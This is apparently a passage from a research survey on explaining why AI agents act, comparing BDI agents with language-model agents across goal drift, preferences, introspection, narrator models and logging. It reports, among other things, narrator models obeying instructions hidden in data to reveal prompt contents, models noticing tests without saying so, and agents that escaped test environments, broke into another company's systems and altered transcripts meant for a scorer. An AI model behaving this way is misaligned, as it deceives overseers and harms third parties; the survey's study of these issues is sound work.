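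If a model passes both tests, its behavior is consistent with that of a roughly rational agent that holds the reported belief. Yamin and colleagues stress that passing doesn't prove the model has the belief, and that a sufficiently sophisticated deceiver could also pass.

### Keeping to a goal over a long task

The explanation also includes the agent's goal. A BDI agent stores its goals until it achieves or drops them, so its log shows which goals it had at any moment. A language-model agent's goal is usually a passage of text, which may have appeared hundreds of steps before the agent acts.

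Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured how well agents kept to a goal set in the system prompt while managing a simulated share portfolio. For example, an agent was told to maximise profits, while emails and news stories pressed it to reduce emissions. Their main score for goal drift is the share of the available budget the agent invested in line with its goal without such pressure, minus the share it invested that way under pressure. If the share falls from 80% to 60%, the score is 0.2.

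When the prompt simply stated the profit goal, the four models scored between 0.51 and 0.93. Telling them to pursue only that goal greatly reduced the drift. In a harder version, the agents had to pursue one goal temporarily and then return to another. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did this almost perfectly over more than 100,000 tokens. The others often failed, more by keeping their old shares than by buying the wrong new ones. They seemed to be continuing the pattern of their earlier actions, since filling the same length of context with a repeated token caused much less drift.

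Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Inherited Goal Drift* and found essentially no drift under pressure in any model except the older GPT-4o-mini. But when other models took over a run in which GPT-4o-mini had already drifted, many of them drifted too, and only GPT-5.1 consistently resisted.

Some of these agents identified the correct goal but did not fully pursue it. After the goal changed from low emissions to profit, they put new money into profitable companies but kept their old low-emission shares. Their statements and new purchases suggest that they no longer cared about emissions, although the old shares could lead an observer to conclude that they did. They may have kept those shares just because they failed to revisit earlier decisions. Unclear instructions can also contribute. GPT-5-mini followed the goal consistently only when the prompt spelled out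 that the whole budget included existing shares.

On more realistic work, agents may keep the goal but change the plan. *3D GameDev Arena* (2026) studied agents that spent hours building browser games, with around a thousand model calls per game. On large tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol's adherence to its initial plan fell from 100% to 91.4% in the last quarter of the run, while its adherence to the goal stayed at 100%. Most of the unplanned work came from changes approved during the run. An explanation based on the initial plan would therefore be out of date.

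The goal can also disappear from the prompt. Software for long tasks often replaces old text with a summary to save space. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) simulated this with 20 project requirements, each mentioned once. After three rounds of summarising, only 46% remained, and common defaults tended to replace the lost ones. If an agent uses Python 3.12 when the user asked for 3.11, an investigator should check whether the request was still in the prompt before concluding that the agent preferred the newer version.

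Missing text doesn't explain every lapse. The survey *The Horizon Gap* (2026) describes agents running a simulated vending-machine business that sometimes got stuck in loops, with no clear link to how full the prompt was. Text outside the instructions can also affect what an agent does. According to *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026), coding agents increasingly broke their instructions when surrounding comments appealed to a value such as security or privacy.

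An agent's failure to reach a goal doesn't show that it lacked the goal either, because the task may have been too hard. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tested gpt-oss-20b in an earlier version of the maze. When they removed the door and left a useless key, the agent reached the goal in 98.9% of runs, but it still picked up the key in 17%, and 75% of its wasted moves were towards the key. "It wanted to reach the goal" is a good explanation of most of the agent's moves, but a poor explanation of the wasted moves towards the key.

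### Stated preferences and choices

An explainer could also ask a model what it prefers and use the answer as a valuing. Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people report, from revealed preferences, which their choices show. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) applies this distinction to language models by comparing the principles they endorse in general with their decisions in specific scenarios.

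Many such scenarios are still hypothetical. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) uses a stricter test, in which 20 models had to carry out the tasks they chose. The available answers also affect the results. *Mind the GAP* reports that stated preferences matched forced choices much better when models could answer the general questions neutrally. When they could also stay neutral in the specific scenarios, many did so consistently, and the match almost vanished.

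Even a very consistent preference may have little influence outside the setting where it was measured. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, asked seven models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as two government policies. They fitted a ranking to each model's choices, and it predicted 94% of held-out choices. They then gave the models writing tasks and told them that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the work won a competition.

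If the preferences worked as motives, the models should have written better essays for prizes they ranked highly. Judges who did not know the prize chose those essays 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models could write better, since essays written after a direct appeal for effort won 76.8% of comparisons. So a model's preference for a policy might explain why it picked that policy from a pair, but not why it wrote a good essay.

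Preferences inferred from behaviour seem to predict choices in new situations better than standard preference tests do. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, studied three games in which personal gain conflicts with the common good. Standard tests did not consistently predict how the language models played, but a behavioural model of their play in one game helped to predict their choices in the others. The behavioural model allows for mistakes such as short-sighted planning or repeating the last move. Without that allowance, an explainer might call an agent selfish when it had only failed to look ahead.

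### Summary or mechanism

All of these studies use words such as "belief" and "preference", but researchers and philosophers disagree about what it means to have one. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) describes a range of theories. At one end, a belief or desire is just a disposition to act in certain ways. At the other, it requires an internal state that represents what the agent believes or wants.

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether belief is at least a useful summary of behaviour. They gave models 500 cases in each of three areas, including kidney disease and the party game Werewolf. The models answered 16 questions about each case, giving a probability for some and a decision or a bet for others. Smolin and Wilder then inferred a model's degree of belief, a single number, from some of its answers and tried to predict its other answers from that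 number.

For the strongest models, the predictions usually ranked two cases correctly 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. They were much less accurate for weaker models. The method avoids the circularity of inferring a belief from the action it is supposed to explain, because the evidence for the belief comes from different answers.

The belief also depended on the run. When two models reasoned about the same case several times, about half of the variation in their reported probabilities came from differences in the reasoning. Someone explaining a particular action should therefore estimate the belief from the run that produced it, not from a new conversation with the same model.

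Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could agree with all their results and still deny that the models have beliefs. A single number can predict a model's answers even if nothing inside the model corresponds to it. This is no objection for people who think of beliefs as patterns in behaviour, but those who think of beliefs as parts of a mechanism still need evidence that the number corresponds to something inside the model.

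The two views allow an explainer to make different claims about the coffee agent:

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| It acted as if it believed Ann was out | The same belief predicts its other choices in that run |
| Its sentence about Ann led it to the kitchen | Changing the sentence, along with any conclusion drawn from it, changes how often it goes there |
| An internal belief that Ann was out led it to the kitchen | A probe finds the information, and editing it changes how often the agent goes there |

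Knowing that a belief predicts an action is enough for a user who wants to know what the agent will do next, but an engineer who wants to know which part to repair also needs to know whether the belief helps to produce the action. This difference seldom matters with a BDI agent, because its stored belief does both.

Even the first claim needs more evidence than a record of what the agent usually does. *Explaining Agent Intentions* (Montese, 2026) describes a method that infers an agent's intentions from how likely it is to achieve each possible aim. For example, a self-driving car that nearly always avoids collisions gets a high score for intending to avoid them. But a score can be high because the agent strongly wants to achieve the aim or because the aim is easy to achieve. The coffee agent might end up in the kitchen most days because it prefers the coffee there, or because the kitchen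 is always open and Ann is usually out. Montese is working on a way to separate these explanations by comparing the agent's score with the highest score it could get if it always acted towards that aim.

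## Asking the agent why it acted

Someone could ask an agent why it acted instead of inferring its beliefs and goals from its behaviour. A BDI agent can answer by searching its stored records, but a language-model agent has to write new text.

### Questions from programmers

*Debugging Agent Programs with “Why?” Questions* (Winikoff, 2017) describes software that answers programmers' questions about BDI agents. Winikoff took the idea from the Whyline, a tool that lets a programmer select a step in a program's log and ask why it happened. Ko and Myers created the Whyline and tried it with users of the teaching language Alice, where it cut debugging time by a factor of eight.

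Winikoff's software lets a programmer ask four questions: why the agent took a step, why it didn't take one, why it believed something and why it didn't believe something. The software answers with an earlier point where the agent could have gone another way, which would have changed the behaviour or belief in question. There are usually many such points, so it returns the closest one, and the programmer can then ask about that. The chain of questions ends at the agent's initial goal, which the programmer supplied.

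The software answers "why did you take this step?" with four facts: the agent had the relevant goal, the chosen plan's condition was true, every plan listed before it was unusable or had already failed, and the earlier steps of the chosen plan had succeeded. To explain a belief, the software searches backwards for the step that made it true.

A missing belief is harder to explain. Something may have made it false, or the agent may never have taken a step that would have made it true. Many plans could contain such a step, so Winikoff calls explanations based on a missing step speculative. He suggests giving them only on request or when the belief has never been true.

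In his worked example, a robot has to deliver a red, a yellow and a blue block in that order. Near the end, it tries to pick up a blue block and fails because it is already holding another one. The programmer asks why it tried. The software gives two reasons. The robot had the goal of delivering blocks, and the condition of its pick-up plan was true because this block was blue, blue was the next colour, and the robot was not holding this block.

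The programmer then asks why the robot didn't go to the delivery point instead, and learns that it did so later. The programmer next asks why the condition was true, and the software traces this to when the robot put down the yellow block. Finally, the programmer asks why the robot believed that it was not holding the blue block, and learns that it had believed this since the start. That seems odd, and it leads the programmer to the bug. The condition checks whether the robot is holding this particular block, when it should check whether the robot is holding any block.

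The software could only report when the condition had become true, so the programmer had to see from that report that the condition was wrong. But the programmer could trust each answer, because the interpreter had used exactly the beliefs given in the answer. *The "Why did you do that?" Button* (Koeman, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) applied this kind of debugging to questions from people who use robots.

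### AskWhy and TellWhy

Other software can ask the questions too. AgentSpeaX, which computes explanations from plan instances, adds two message types to a standard language that BDI agents use to communicate. An AskWhy message contains an action, the time it happened and, optionally, an alternative the sender has in mind. The sender suspends the intention that needs the answer, continues its other work, and resumes the intention when it receives a TellWhy message containing the explanatory factors.

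An agent can also send a TellWhy message that nobody requested, and the recipient just stores the explanation. Winikoff and colleagues leave open what the recipient does with it. It might put the factors into words for a user, consider them in its own decisions or ask a follow-up question.

A separate program, the explainer, builds the log while the agent runs and works out the answer from it. If someone asks about an action that is not in the log at the stated time, the explainer returns an empty set of factors. This is a useful safeguard because a question can wrongly assume that an action happened, and a language model can easily supply a reason for an action the agent never took.

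### Finding where two versions of events differ

A single answer may include much that the user already knows. In *Explaining BDI agent behaviour through dialogue*, Dennis and Oren (2022) let the user and the agent compare their versions of events until they find a difference. Each version covers the agent's plans, the priority order of those plans, the agent's beliefs and what it perceived.

In a dialogue between the user and the agent, one side starts by asking why the agent did or did not do something at a given time. A question about an action is answered with the plan that produced it, a question about a plan with the beliefs that made it usable, and a question about a belief with an observation or an earlier plan that added it. At each step, the other side can agree, ask for a reason or put forward its own version. When the user asks why something did not happen, the agent can also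 ask why the user expected it.

The following short example uses the coffee task, with invented times. Suppose that this agent, like Jo, likes Ann's coffee best, and that a user who saw Ann at her desk expects the agent to go to her office.

| Time | User's version | Agent's version |
|---|---|---|
| 9:50 | Ann is in | Ann is in |
| 10:00 | Ann is still in | The agent checks the office and finds that Ann is out |
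| 10:01 | The agent selects the office plan | The agent selects the kitchen plan |
| 10:02 | The agent walks to the office | The agent takes its own card |

The user asks why the agent did not walk to the office at 10:02, and the agent asks why it should have. The user replies that the agent should have selected the office plan a minute earlier. The agent asks why, and the user says that Ann was in from 9:50 to 10:01. The agent disagrees, saying that she was out from 10:00. The user asks why it believed that, and the agent answers that it perceived that she was out when it checked.

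The dialogue stops there because an observation comes from outside the agent, and its program contains no further reason for it. The user now knows that the disagreement is about what happened at 10:00, not about how the agent ranks its options. Ann may have left after 9:50, or the agent's check may have been faulty, but the user can't tell which from the dialogue.

If both sides agreed that Ann was in, the agent could answer the user's office plan with its own kitchen plan, and the dialogue would end when they found that they rank the two plans differently. A dialogue can also end when one side mentions a plan that the other doesn't know.

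Dennis and Oren prove that the dialogue always ends, essentially because the answers keep moving back in time. They also prove that if the two sides disagree about an action, some dialogue will reach the cause. They put the maximum number of moves on the order of *gTk*, where *g* is the number of beliefs in a plan's condition, *T* is the number of points in time and *k* is the number of plans. Each side can ask "why?" only about claims it disagrees with, to keep real dialogues much shorter.

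These proofs assume that both sides reason correctly from their own versions. People forget things and overlook rules, and Dennis and Oren leave that problem for later work. In their implementation, a second program plays the human. They chose their two sample dialogues from a large number because they made intuitive sense. A person would also need some idea of the agent's plans, which most people who want coffee have probably never thought about.

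### What a language model can draw on

When the user asked the language-model agent why it took its own card, it answered that it did not want to bother a colleague. If the prompt still contained the request, the tool results and the actions, the model could have based this answer on them, but anyone else could read the same text. The prompt may also have included the reasoning trace, but some software removes old reasoning before the next message, in which case the model has to answer without it.

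The model may also have information that an outside reader lacks. When it writes each token, it can use its activations from earlier tokens. If the same model reads the same text again, it computes practically the same activations, so it might report something about the colleague that it had worked out but never written down. This isn't possible if a different model answers the question, or if the software has replaced the original text with a summary.

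The model has no access to some of what the user wants to know. Suppose it assigned a 60% probability to using its own card and 40% to borrowing the colleague's, and the software randomly drew the first. The model might be able to identify what favoured each option, but no reason explains why it used its own card in this run instead of the colleague's. It also has no record of what it would have done if the colleague had offered the card, so it can only predict that, as an outsider would.

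### Experiments on self-knowledge

To show self-knowledge, a model has to describe itself better than an outsider with the same evidence could. In 2024, Binder, Chua and colleagues tested this in *Looking Inward*. They trained models to predict features of their own answers to hypothetical prompts, such as the second character of the answer. They then trained a different model to predict the first model's answers, using the same data about the first model's behaviour. Llama 3 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly about 49% of the time, while GPT-4o, a stronger model, predicted Llama's behaviour correctly about 32% of the time.

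When further training changed a model's behaviour, its predictions shifted towards the new behaviour. The advantage appeared on simple tasks but not on the more complex ones tested. Predicting an answer is also different from explaining it. The coffee agent might correctly predict that it would take its own card again but be unable to explain why.

Plunkett, Morris and colleagues came closer to explanation in *Self-Interpretability* (2025). They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to make choices, for example between flats, using randomly generated weights for features such as natural light and quiet. The training data included examples of the choices but not the weights. When asked how much each feature mattered to them, the models reported weights that correlated at roughly 0.5 with the real ones. After the models were trained on accurate reports about some kinds of choice, the correlation for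 other kinds rose to roughly 0.75.

This is good evidence that a model can report something like a valuing that it never read in a text. But a correlation of 0.5 means the reports account for only about a quarter of the variation in the real weights, and a correlation of 0.75 means they account for a little over half. The weights also describe a general tendency, so they don't show that a particular feature decided a particular choice.

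In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, also from 2025, Jack Lindsey tested whether models notice changes to their internal state. He recorded the pattern of activations associated with a concept, added it to a model's activations during an unrelated conversation, and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. At the best setting, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. It almost never reported an injected thought when there was none.

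Another of Lindsey's experiments is more relevant to explaining actions. He put an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's answer and asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model usually answered that the word was an accident. When he also added the pattern for that word to the model's earlier activations, the model more often answered that the word was intended and made up a reason for it.

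The model therefore seems to have used its earlier internal state, not just the text, to judge whether it had meant to say the word. But the reason it gave was false, because Lindsey had put the word there. By the same mechanism, the coffee agent might correctly report that it had meant to take its own card and still make up its reason, that it didn't want to bother a colleague.

Self-reports can also leave out things that mattered, as the reported probabilities did in Yamin and colleagues' 2026 medical tests. And models are doing more of their work without writing it down, so an answer based on the transcript will miss it.

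### A model that explains another agent

Developers can also have a separate language model read data about the agent and narrate what it is doing. In *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents*, Raval, Shenoy and Vaidheeswaran (2026) tested this with an agent that tracks electricity demand in Germany and adjusts generation. The agent, which is not a language model, holds its belief about demand as an explicit estimate with a stated uncertainty, so the researchers could compare each explanation with what the agent believed.

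At each step, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus or Gemini received the agent's previous and current estimates, the latest observation, the forecast and the action. The model was prompted to explain in one sentence why the agent chose that action.

For ten steps in a row, the researchers added 600 megawatts to the observed demand, which moved the agent's estimate by up to 490 megawatts. None of the 30 explanations mentioned anything suspicious. In one, GPT-4o described an increase in generation as a routine response to rising demand.

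This doesn't make the explanations unfaithful, because the agent believed the inflated figure. The false reading was only about one and a half times the agent's normal error, and Raval and colleagues did not check whether a simple statistical alarm would have caught it. Still, the result shows that an operator shouldn't rely on such a narrator to detect a bad sensor. In Dennis and Oren's dialogue, an operator with a second source of data would trace the disagreement to the observation.

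The narrators did worse when the agent made a poor choice. Raval and colleagues gave each narrator 20 cases in which the agent had adjusted generation in the wrong direction, although its own planner rated an opposite action as better. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus each justified the action in 16 cases, and Gemini did so in 19. The narrators quoted correct figures but presented the mistakes as being cautious about costs, smoothing demand or following the forecast.

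The models could not determine the agent's real reason because their input did not include the scores the agent used to compare its actions. The prompt still required a reason, so they gave one. The exact rates are uncertain because the sample is small and the researchers did not record how they selected the cases. For the two models that scored 16 out of 20, the 95% interval runs from 58% to 92%.

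No user took part in this experiment. The pressure to agree came from the request, which presented the action as a deliberate choice and assumed a good reason for it. Earlier studies cited by Raval and colleagues found that language models also shift their answers towards what the user appears to believe, and someone who asks "why did you avoid bothering your colleague?" has already suggested an answer.

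Raval and colleagues propose asking whether the data justify the action, or having the narrator compare the action with the next-best option. They have not tested either idea. Both seem sensible, but the second requires a record of how the agent rated its options, which a language-model agent doesn't produce.

A narrator can also follow instructions hidden in the data it reads. When the researchers put such instructions in a field describing the source of an observation, all three models revealed information from elsewhere in their prompts. The study doesn't report how many attempts this took. The risk is probably greater with language-model agents, whose logs are full of web pages, emails and other text written by strangers.

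### Translating internal activity into text

Researchers have also begun to read a model's activations without asking it anything. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) do this with two copies of the model under study. The first copy turns an activation into a written description, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. The researchers train the two copies together to make the rebuilt activation as close as possible to the original.

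A description that allows this must contain real information about the activation. But it could also contain false details, because the training does not explicitly reward faithful or even readable descriptions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions nevertheless became more informative during training. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, they used the tool to find cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so, and they checked these findings with independent methods.

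A simpler tool, the Jacobian lens, identifies the concepts that a model represents partway through its computation. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report preliminary work on a version that more reliably identifies the intermediate results a model uses in its reasoning.

An investigator could apply tools like these to the coffee agent's activations from just before it took its card. The output would be better evidence than a remark the agent makes in the evening. If the output included something about not wanting to bother people, that idea was probably present at the time, but the investigator would still have to test whether it led to the choice.

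Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* why Anthropic is putting more effort into tools that translate activations into text. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning traces are harder to monitor than those of GPT-5.6 Sol. The tools now underlie monitors that Anthropic runs in production, but the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

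The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is similarly cautious about monitoring techniques in general, and its *Technical primer* (2026) describes many of them as new and their limits as poorly understood. A monitoring tool that is sometimes wrong can still be useful, because people can investigate its alarms. But a user who is given a translated activation as an explanation usually can't check it.

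Transluce, a research organisation, plans to train a model to answer questions about another model. *Foundation Models for Oversight* (Steinhardt, 2026) describes an assistant that would learn from a large collection of experiments on the model in question. If someone asked whether a reasoning trace had affected an answer, the assistant would turn the question into a testable one and produce data to settle it. It would be more like Winikoff's debugger than a narrator, since each question would start a procedure that other people could check. The plan had not produced results when Steinhardt described it in July 2026.

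### Answering from the log

Sometimes nobody can question the model. In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI escaped from their test environments and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026), the investigators from METR and Redwood Research had no access to the main model involved and worked mostly from about 1,300 transcripts.

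Even the transcripts were not entirely reliable. The agents had expected a scorer to read them and had researched ways to alter them. METR found successful alterations, all small, in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, but could not rule out that it had missed better ones. A log can replace the agent's own account only if separate software writes it and stores it where the agent can't change it.

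With a log like that, parts of Dennis and Oren's dialogue still work for a language-model agent:

| Question in the dialogue | What the log of a language-model agent can provide |
|---|---|
| Did the agent do this? | The tool call and its time, or the absence of one |
| What had it observed? | The tool result or message, and when it arrived |
| Why did you expect something else? | Nothing, but the user can answer this |
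| What did it believe? | Only what the prompt contained |
| Which plan did it select? | Only a plan that the agent wrote down, which it may not have followed |
| Which option did it prefer? | Only what the agent wrote about its preferences |

The disagreement about Ann needs only the first three questions. The user expected a trip to the office because Ann was in at 9:50, but the log shows that the agent's check at 10:00 returned "Ann: out". Ordinary software could find that entry and show the user where the two versions differ as well as the BDI agent could. The entry would not show that the result changed what the agent did.

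Both cards were available, so even a user who knew every observation in the log wouldn't know why the agent chose its own card. A BDI agent would answer with a stored preference. An investigator could test the language-model agent's remark about not bothering a colleague, for instance by adding a note that the colleague is happy to lend the card and rerunning the agent from that point. If it then borrows the card much more often, the remark was probably at least partly right.

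## Building explicit goals and beliefs into the agent

If the coffee agent chose between the two cards by reading a stored preference, developers could check that preference to learn why it left its colleague alone, instead of adding notes and rerunning the agent. BDI researchers therefore advise developers to plan for explanation when they design an agent. Developers of language-model agents have mostly not done so. Agiollo and Omicini describe a trend they call eliminativism, in which developers treat explicit beliefs, goals and intentions as unnecessary and increasingly leave them out.

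There are three main ways to put them back. Developers can run an ordinary BDI agent and use a language model only to translate between its messages and everyday language. They can have the model write plans that an interpreter checks and runs. Or they can have the model write its beliefs and goals into a structured record and then choose its own actions. The designs differ in which part of the software makes each choice:

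| Choice | Model translates | Model writes plans | Model writes a record |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the user's request means | Model | Program or model | Model |
| Which plans exist | Programmer | Model | Model |
| Whether a plan's condition holds | Interpreter | Interpreter | Model |
| Which plan to follow | Interpreter | Usually the interpreter | Model |
| How to word the explanation | Model | Program or model | Model |

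Only the interpreter's choices can have explanations that are faithful by construction, and only if the log is complete enough.

### A model that translates

Gatti, Mascardi and Ferrando's *Let Me Talk to You!* describes ChatBDI, which lets people chat with existing Jason agents. Suppose a user types "Could you get me a coffee?" to a Jason version of the coffee agent. ChatBDI first collects the terms in the agent's program, such as its beliefs, goals and plan conditions. It converts the sentence and each term into an embedding, a list of numbers that tends to be similar for texts with similar meanings, and finds the closest term. If no term is close enough, it tells the user it did not understand. Otherwise, a language model classifies the sentence as a request, a statement or a question, and fills in the details of the term. The agent then receives a formal request to get coffee.

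Jason then determines that Ann is out, drops the office plan and selects the kitchen plan. The language model only interprets the request and words the reply. It has no part in choosing the plan, so software can explain that choice from Jason's log.

A faithful explanation can still mislead if the model mistranslates the user's message. Suppose the user writes "Ann will be back at noon" and the model turns this into the belief that Ann is in her office now. An agent that prefers her coffee will then walk to an empty office. Its explanation, "I went because I believed Ann was in", is accurate but leaves out the earlier translation error. The log should therefore keep the user's original sentence next to its translation.

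Mistranslations were common in the tests. Gatti and colleagues wrote 229 sentences for ten areas, including banking and cooking, and tried several small models that run on a laptop. On average, the software found the right term 82.9% of the time, and the models identified the kind of message 63.6% of the time. The models produced exactly the right content in 25.2% of cases, and got both the kind and the content right in 17.5%. Some of these errors were only wrong capital letters or quotation marks, which ordinary code could fix. The best model for content reached 45%, and larger models would probably do much better. The experiments did not test translating the agent's messages into English, which is the direction that matters for explanations.

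ChatBDI can also answer questions about how an agent handles an event, which is a narrower task than explaining why the agent did something. The agent returns its plans for that event, and the language model describes them. Gatti and colleagues show this with the household robot that fetches beer. The user learns what the robot would do under various conditions, but not which plan it used on a given occasion. An explainer such as AgentSpeaX would have to supply that from the log.

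On the other hand, ChatBDI needed no changes to the agents' own plans. A person joined an auction program written for software bidders through the chat, placed two bids and won.

Another hybrid, NatBDI, gives a language model slightly more to do. According to the survey *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025), its developers write plans in a restricted form of English, and the model judges whether the agent's beliefs imply a plan's condition. For example, it might judge whether "Ann's door is open" implies "Ann is available". The log can show that the model answered yes and that the agent selected the plan as a result, but not why the model answered yes.

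### A model that writes plans

Ciatto, Aguzzi and colleagues, in *Exploiting GenAI for Plan Generation in BDI Agents*, ask a model for plans only when the agent has none. Their test agent moves around a grid and has the goal of reaching home, but it starts without any plan for doing so. The software sends the model a description of the agent's goals, beliefs and possible actions, and the model replies with plans that the interpreter can run. A good reply contains three:

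- If the object is in this cell, do nothing.
- If the object is in a neighbouring cell, move there.
- If the object is not in sight, pick a random free direction, move, and try again.

Picking a random free direction is a new goal that the model generated. When the agent reaches that step, it has no plan for the goal, so the software prompts the model for another plan.

Suppose the agent sees home to the north-east and moves there. Software can explain by construction that the agent had the goal of reaching home, that it believed home was to the north-east, and that this belief satisfied the condition of one plan and ruled out the other two. But if a user asks why the agent didn't follow the wall or ask another agent for directions, the only answer is that it had no such plan, and the reason for that is inside the model.

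The design requires generated plans to use only actions that the agent already has. This prevents imaginary actions, but it does not ensure that the plans work or that the model uses a term as the programmer intended. Ciatto and colleagues ran each of four models five times:

| Model | Runs that reached home | New goals and beliefs per run | Misused goals and beliefs per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 5 of 5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
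| Claude 3.7 | 3 of 5 | 1.0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 2 of 5 | 2.8 | 1.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 of 5 | 1.0 | 0 |

Five runs are too few to rank the models, all of which date from 2025 or earlier. The misuse figures are more interesting for explanation. GPT-4.1 got the agent home in every run, but its plans misused an average of one existing goal per run. An explanation that cites a misused goal would be faithful to the program but would mislead a reader who knows how the programmer defined that goal.

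In their work on AgentSpeaX, Winikoff and colleagues raise the related concern that generated plans lack a stable symbolic structure and so may be harder to trace. A goal might be called "random free direction" in one run and "explore" in the next. AgentSpeaX could process either, but rules that translate particular goals into language for users would fail whenever the name changed. Developers would also find it harder to compare explanations across runs.

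Lawton, Sacharny and Henderson (2026), in *A Self-Aware BDI Agent for LLM-Driven Reasoning*, ran into this problem with names. Their agent answers questions from the GAIA benchmark. A model extracts beliefs and a goal from the question, then writes a plan as a set of steps. Each step has a condition that should hold when the step finishes, and separate software checks whether it does.

One question is how many thousand hours the runner Eliud Kipchoge would need to cover the distance to the Moon at his record marathon pace. The agent's plan is to look up the pace and the distance, divide one by the other, and round the result. In one run, the agent looked up the speed of light instead of Kipchoge's pace and eventually answered 0.00036 hours, when the correct answer was 17 thousand. About 90% of the conditions in the agent's plans require only that a value with a certain name exists, so they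 can't catch this kind of mistake.

The explicit steps would at least help a developer find the error, because the log shows which search went wrong and which calculation used the result. The log can't show why the model searched for the speed of light. It also can't fully show why the agent chose a particular plan, because this system gives the model the whole plan library and asks which plan fits.

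To make plans reusable, Lawton and colleagues tell the model to prefer general names such as "numerator" to specific ones such as "distance". This makes explanations harder to read, because they say that the agent fetched the "numerator" instead of the "distance". In the paper's example, the model gives the name "target_entity" to both the distance to the Moon and Kipchoge's speed. The software merges new beliefs into its store by name, so a new fact could overwrite an older one with the same name. In other runs, a step saved its result under an unexpected name, and the later steps that needed it never started.

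With Qwen3-8B, a small model, the agent answered 5 of 53 questions correctly, whether it started with no plans or with 52 saved from earlier runs. With three attempts at each question, it answered 7 correctly. Lawton and colleagues mainly blame unreliable web searches and poor choices of tool. They did not test the same model without the BDI structure, so the results don't show whether the structure helped.

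In *Self-Evolving Software Agents* (Robol and Giorgini, 2026), the model can also add new goals and change the agent's code when the agent encounters something its current knowledge and goals can't handle. The prototype discovered goals and produced working behaviour in a simulated delivery task, but Robol and Giorgini report no success rates. They also found that the agent did not reliably keep useful behaviour as its surroundings became more complex. To explain such an agent, a developer would need to save every version of its goals and plans, because the current program may not be the one that was running when the agent acted.

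### A model that writes a record

A developer can also tell a language-model agent to fill in a form before it acts. The coffee agent might write that its goal is coffee, that Ann is out and that it prefers its own card. The completed form looks like a BDI agent's memory, but no interpreter uses it to select a plan. The model processes the form as more text, and the agent's action may depend on other text instead.

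How much a belief record constrains the agent depends on what else is in the prompt. In *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), the model writes an updated probability and a summary of the evidence in the same output as its next action. The prompt also contains the entire history, so the paper accurately describes the record as an additional scratchpad.

*ABBEL* (2025) uses a stricter arrangement, in which the model chooses an action from its instructions and its written beliefs, without seeing earlier observations. After the action, it receives the new observation and rewrites its beliefs. If the coffee agent worked this way, the result of checking Ann's office could affect later actions only through what the model wrote about it. An explainer could rule out, as an influence on a later action, any earlier observation that did not affect the written beliefs. But the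 explainer still couldn't assume that every written belief affected the action.

*Agent-BRACE* (2026) divides the work between a model that writes beliefs and a model that acts. The beliefs are short, separate claims with stated levels of confidence, which an investigator could edit one at a time. *Belief-State Engine* (2026) calculates beliefs outside the language model with a Bayesian filter, which is ordinary code that updates probabilities after each observation. The filter then passes the beliefs to the model. An investigator can explain from how the filter works why a belief has a certain value, but the model still chooses the action.

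### Reasons written at the poker table

In *TriEx*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of record on six language models playing Texas hold'em. In this form of poker, players have private cards and bet in four rounds, and shared cards appear on the table after the first round. The models played against each other and against five simple programs with fixed styles, such as raising aggressively with almost any hand.

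Before each action, the model writes a sentence or two of explanation and fills in several fields. It rates its hand as weak, medium or strong, and its attitude to risk as conservative, neutral or aggressive. It also selects a goal, such as minimising its loss or bluffing, and names at most one opponent profile that influenced it.

The profiles are the agent's beliefs about the other players. After each hand, the model receives statistics on how an opponent has played and rates that opponent from 0 to 1 on five traits, including aggressiveness and risk tolerance. The software limits each rating change to 0.05 per hand, then includes the profiles in the prompt for later decisions.

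Suppose an agent facing a large bet writes that its hand is weak, that it wants to minimise its loss and that the opponent is aggressive, and then folds. The software guarantees that these reasons came before the fold and that the opponent's profile was in the prompt, but not that either affected the fold. The software can also change an action. If an agent facing a bet illegally tries to stay in without paying, the software makes it fold. The correct explanation of that fold is in the code, whatever reasons the agent wrote.

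Wang and colleagues audited 2,427 decisions in two ways. A set of fixed rules looked for contradictions and missing claims, while language models acting as judges compared the explanation with the action, the cards and the bets. Both could flag an explanation as a rationalisation, meaning one that was probably made up to justify the action:

| Betting round | Decisions | Flagged by the judges | Flagged by the rules |
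|---|---|---|---|
| Before the shared cards | 1,533 | 31% | 15% |
| After three shared cards | 411 | 61% | 27% |
| After the fourth | 291 | 64% | 33% |
| After the fifth | 192 | 65% | 39% |

The judges also flagged 77% of explanations for high-risk actions and 38% of those for other actions. The rules flagged all 278 high-risk actions, so they may treat high risk itself as a sign of rationalisation.

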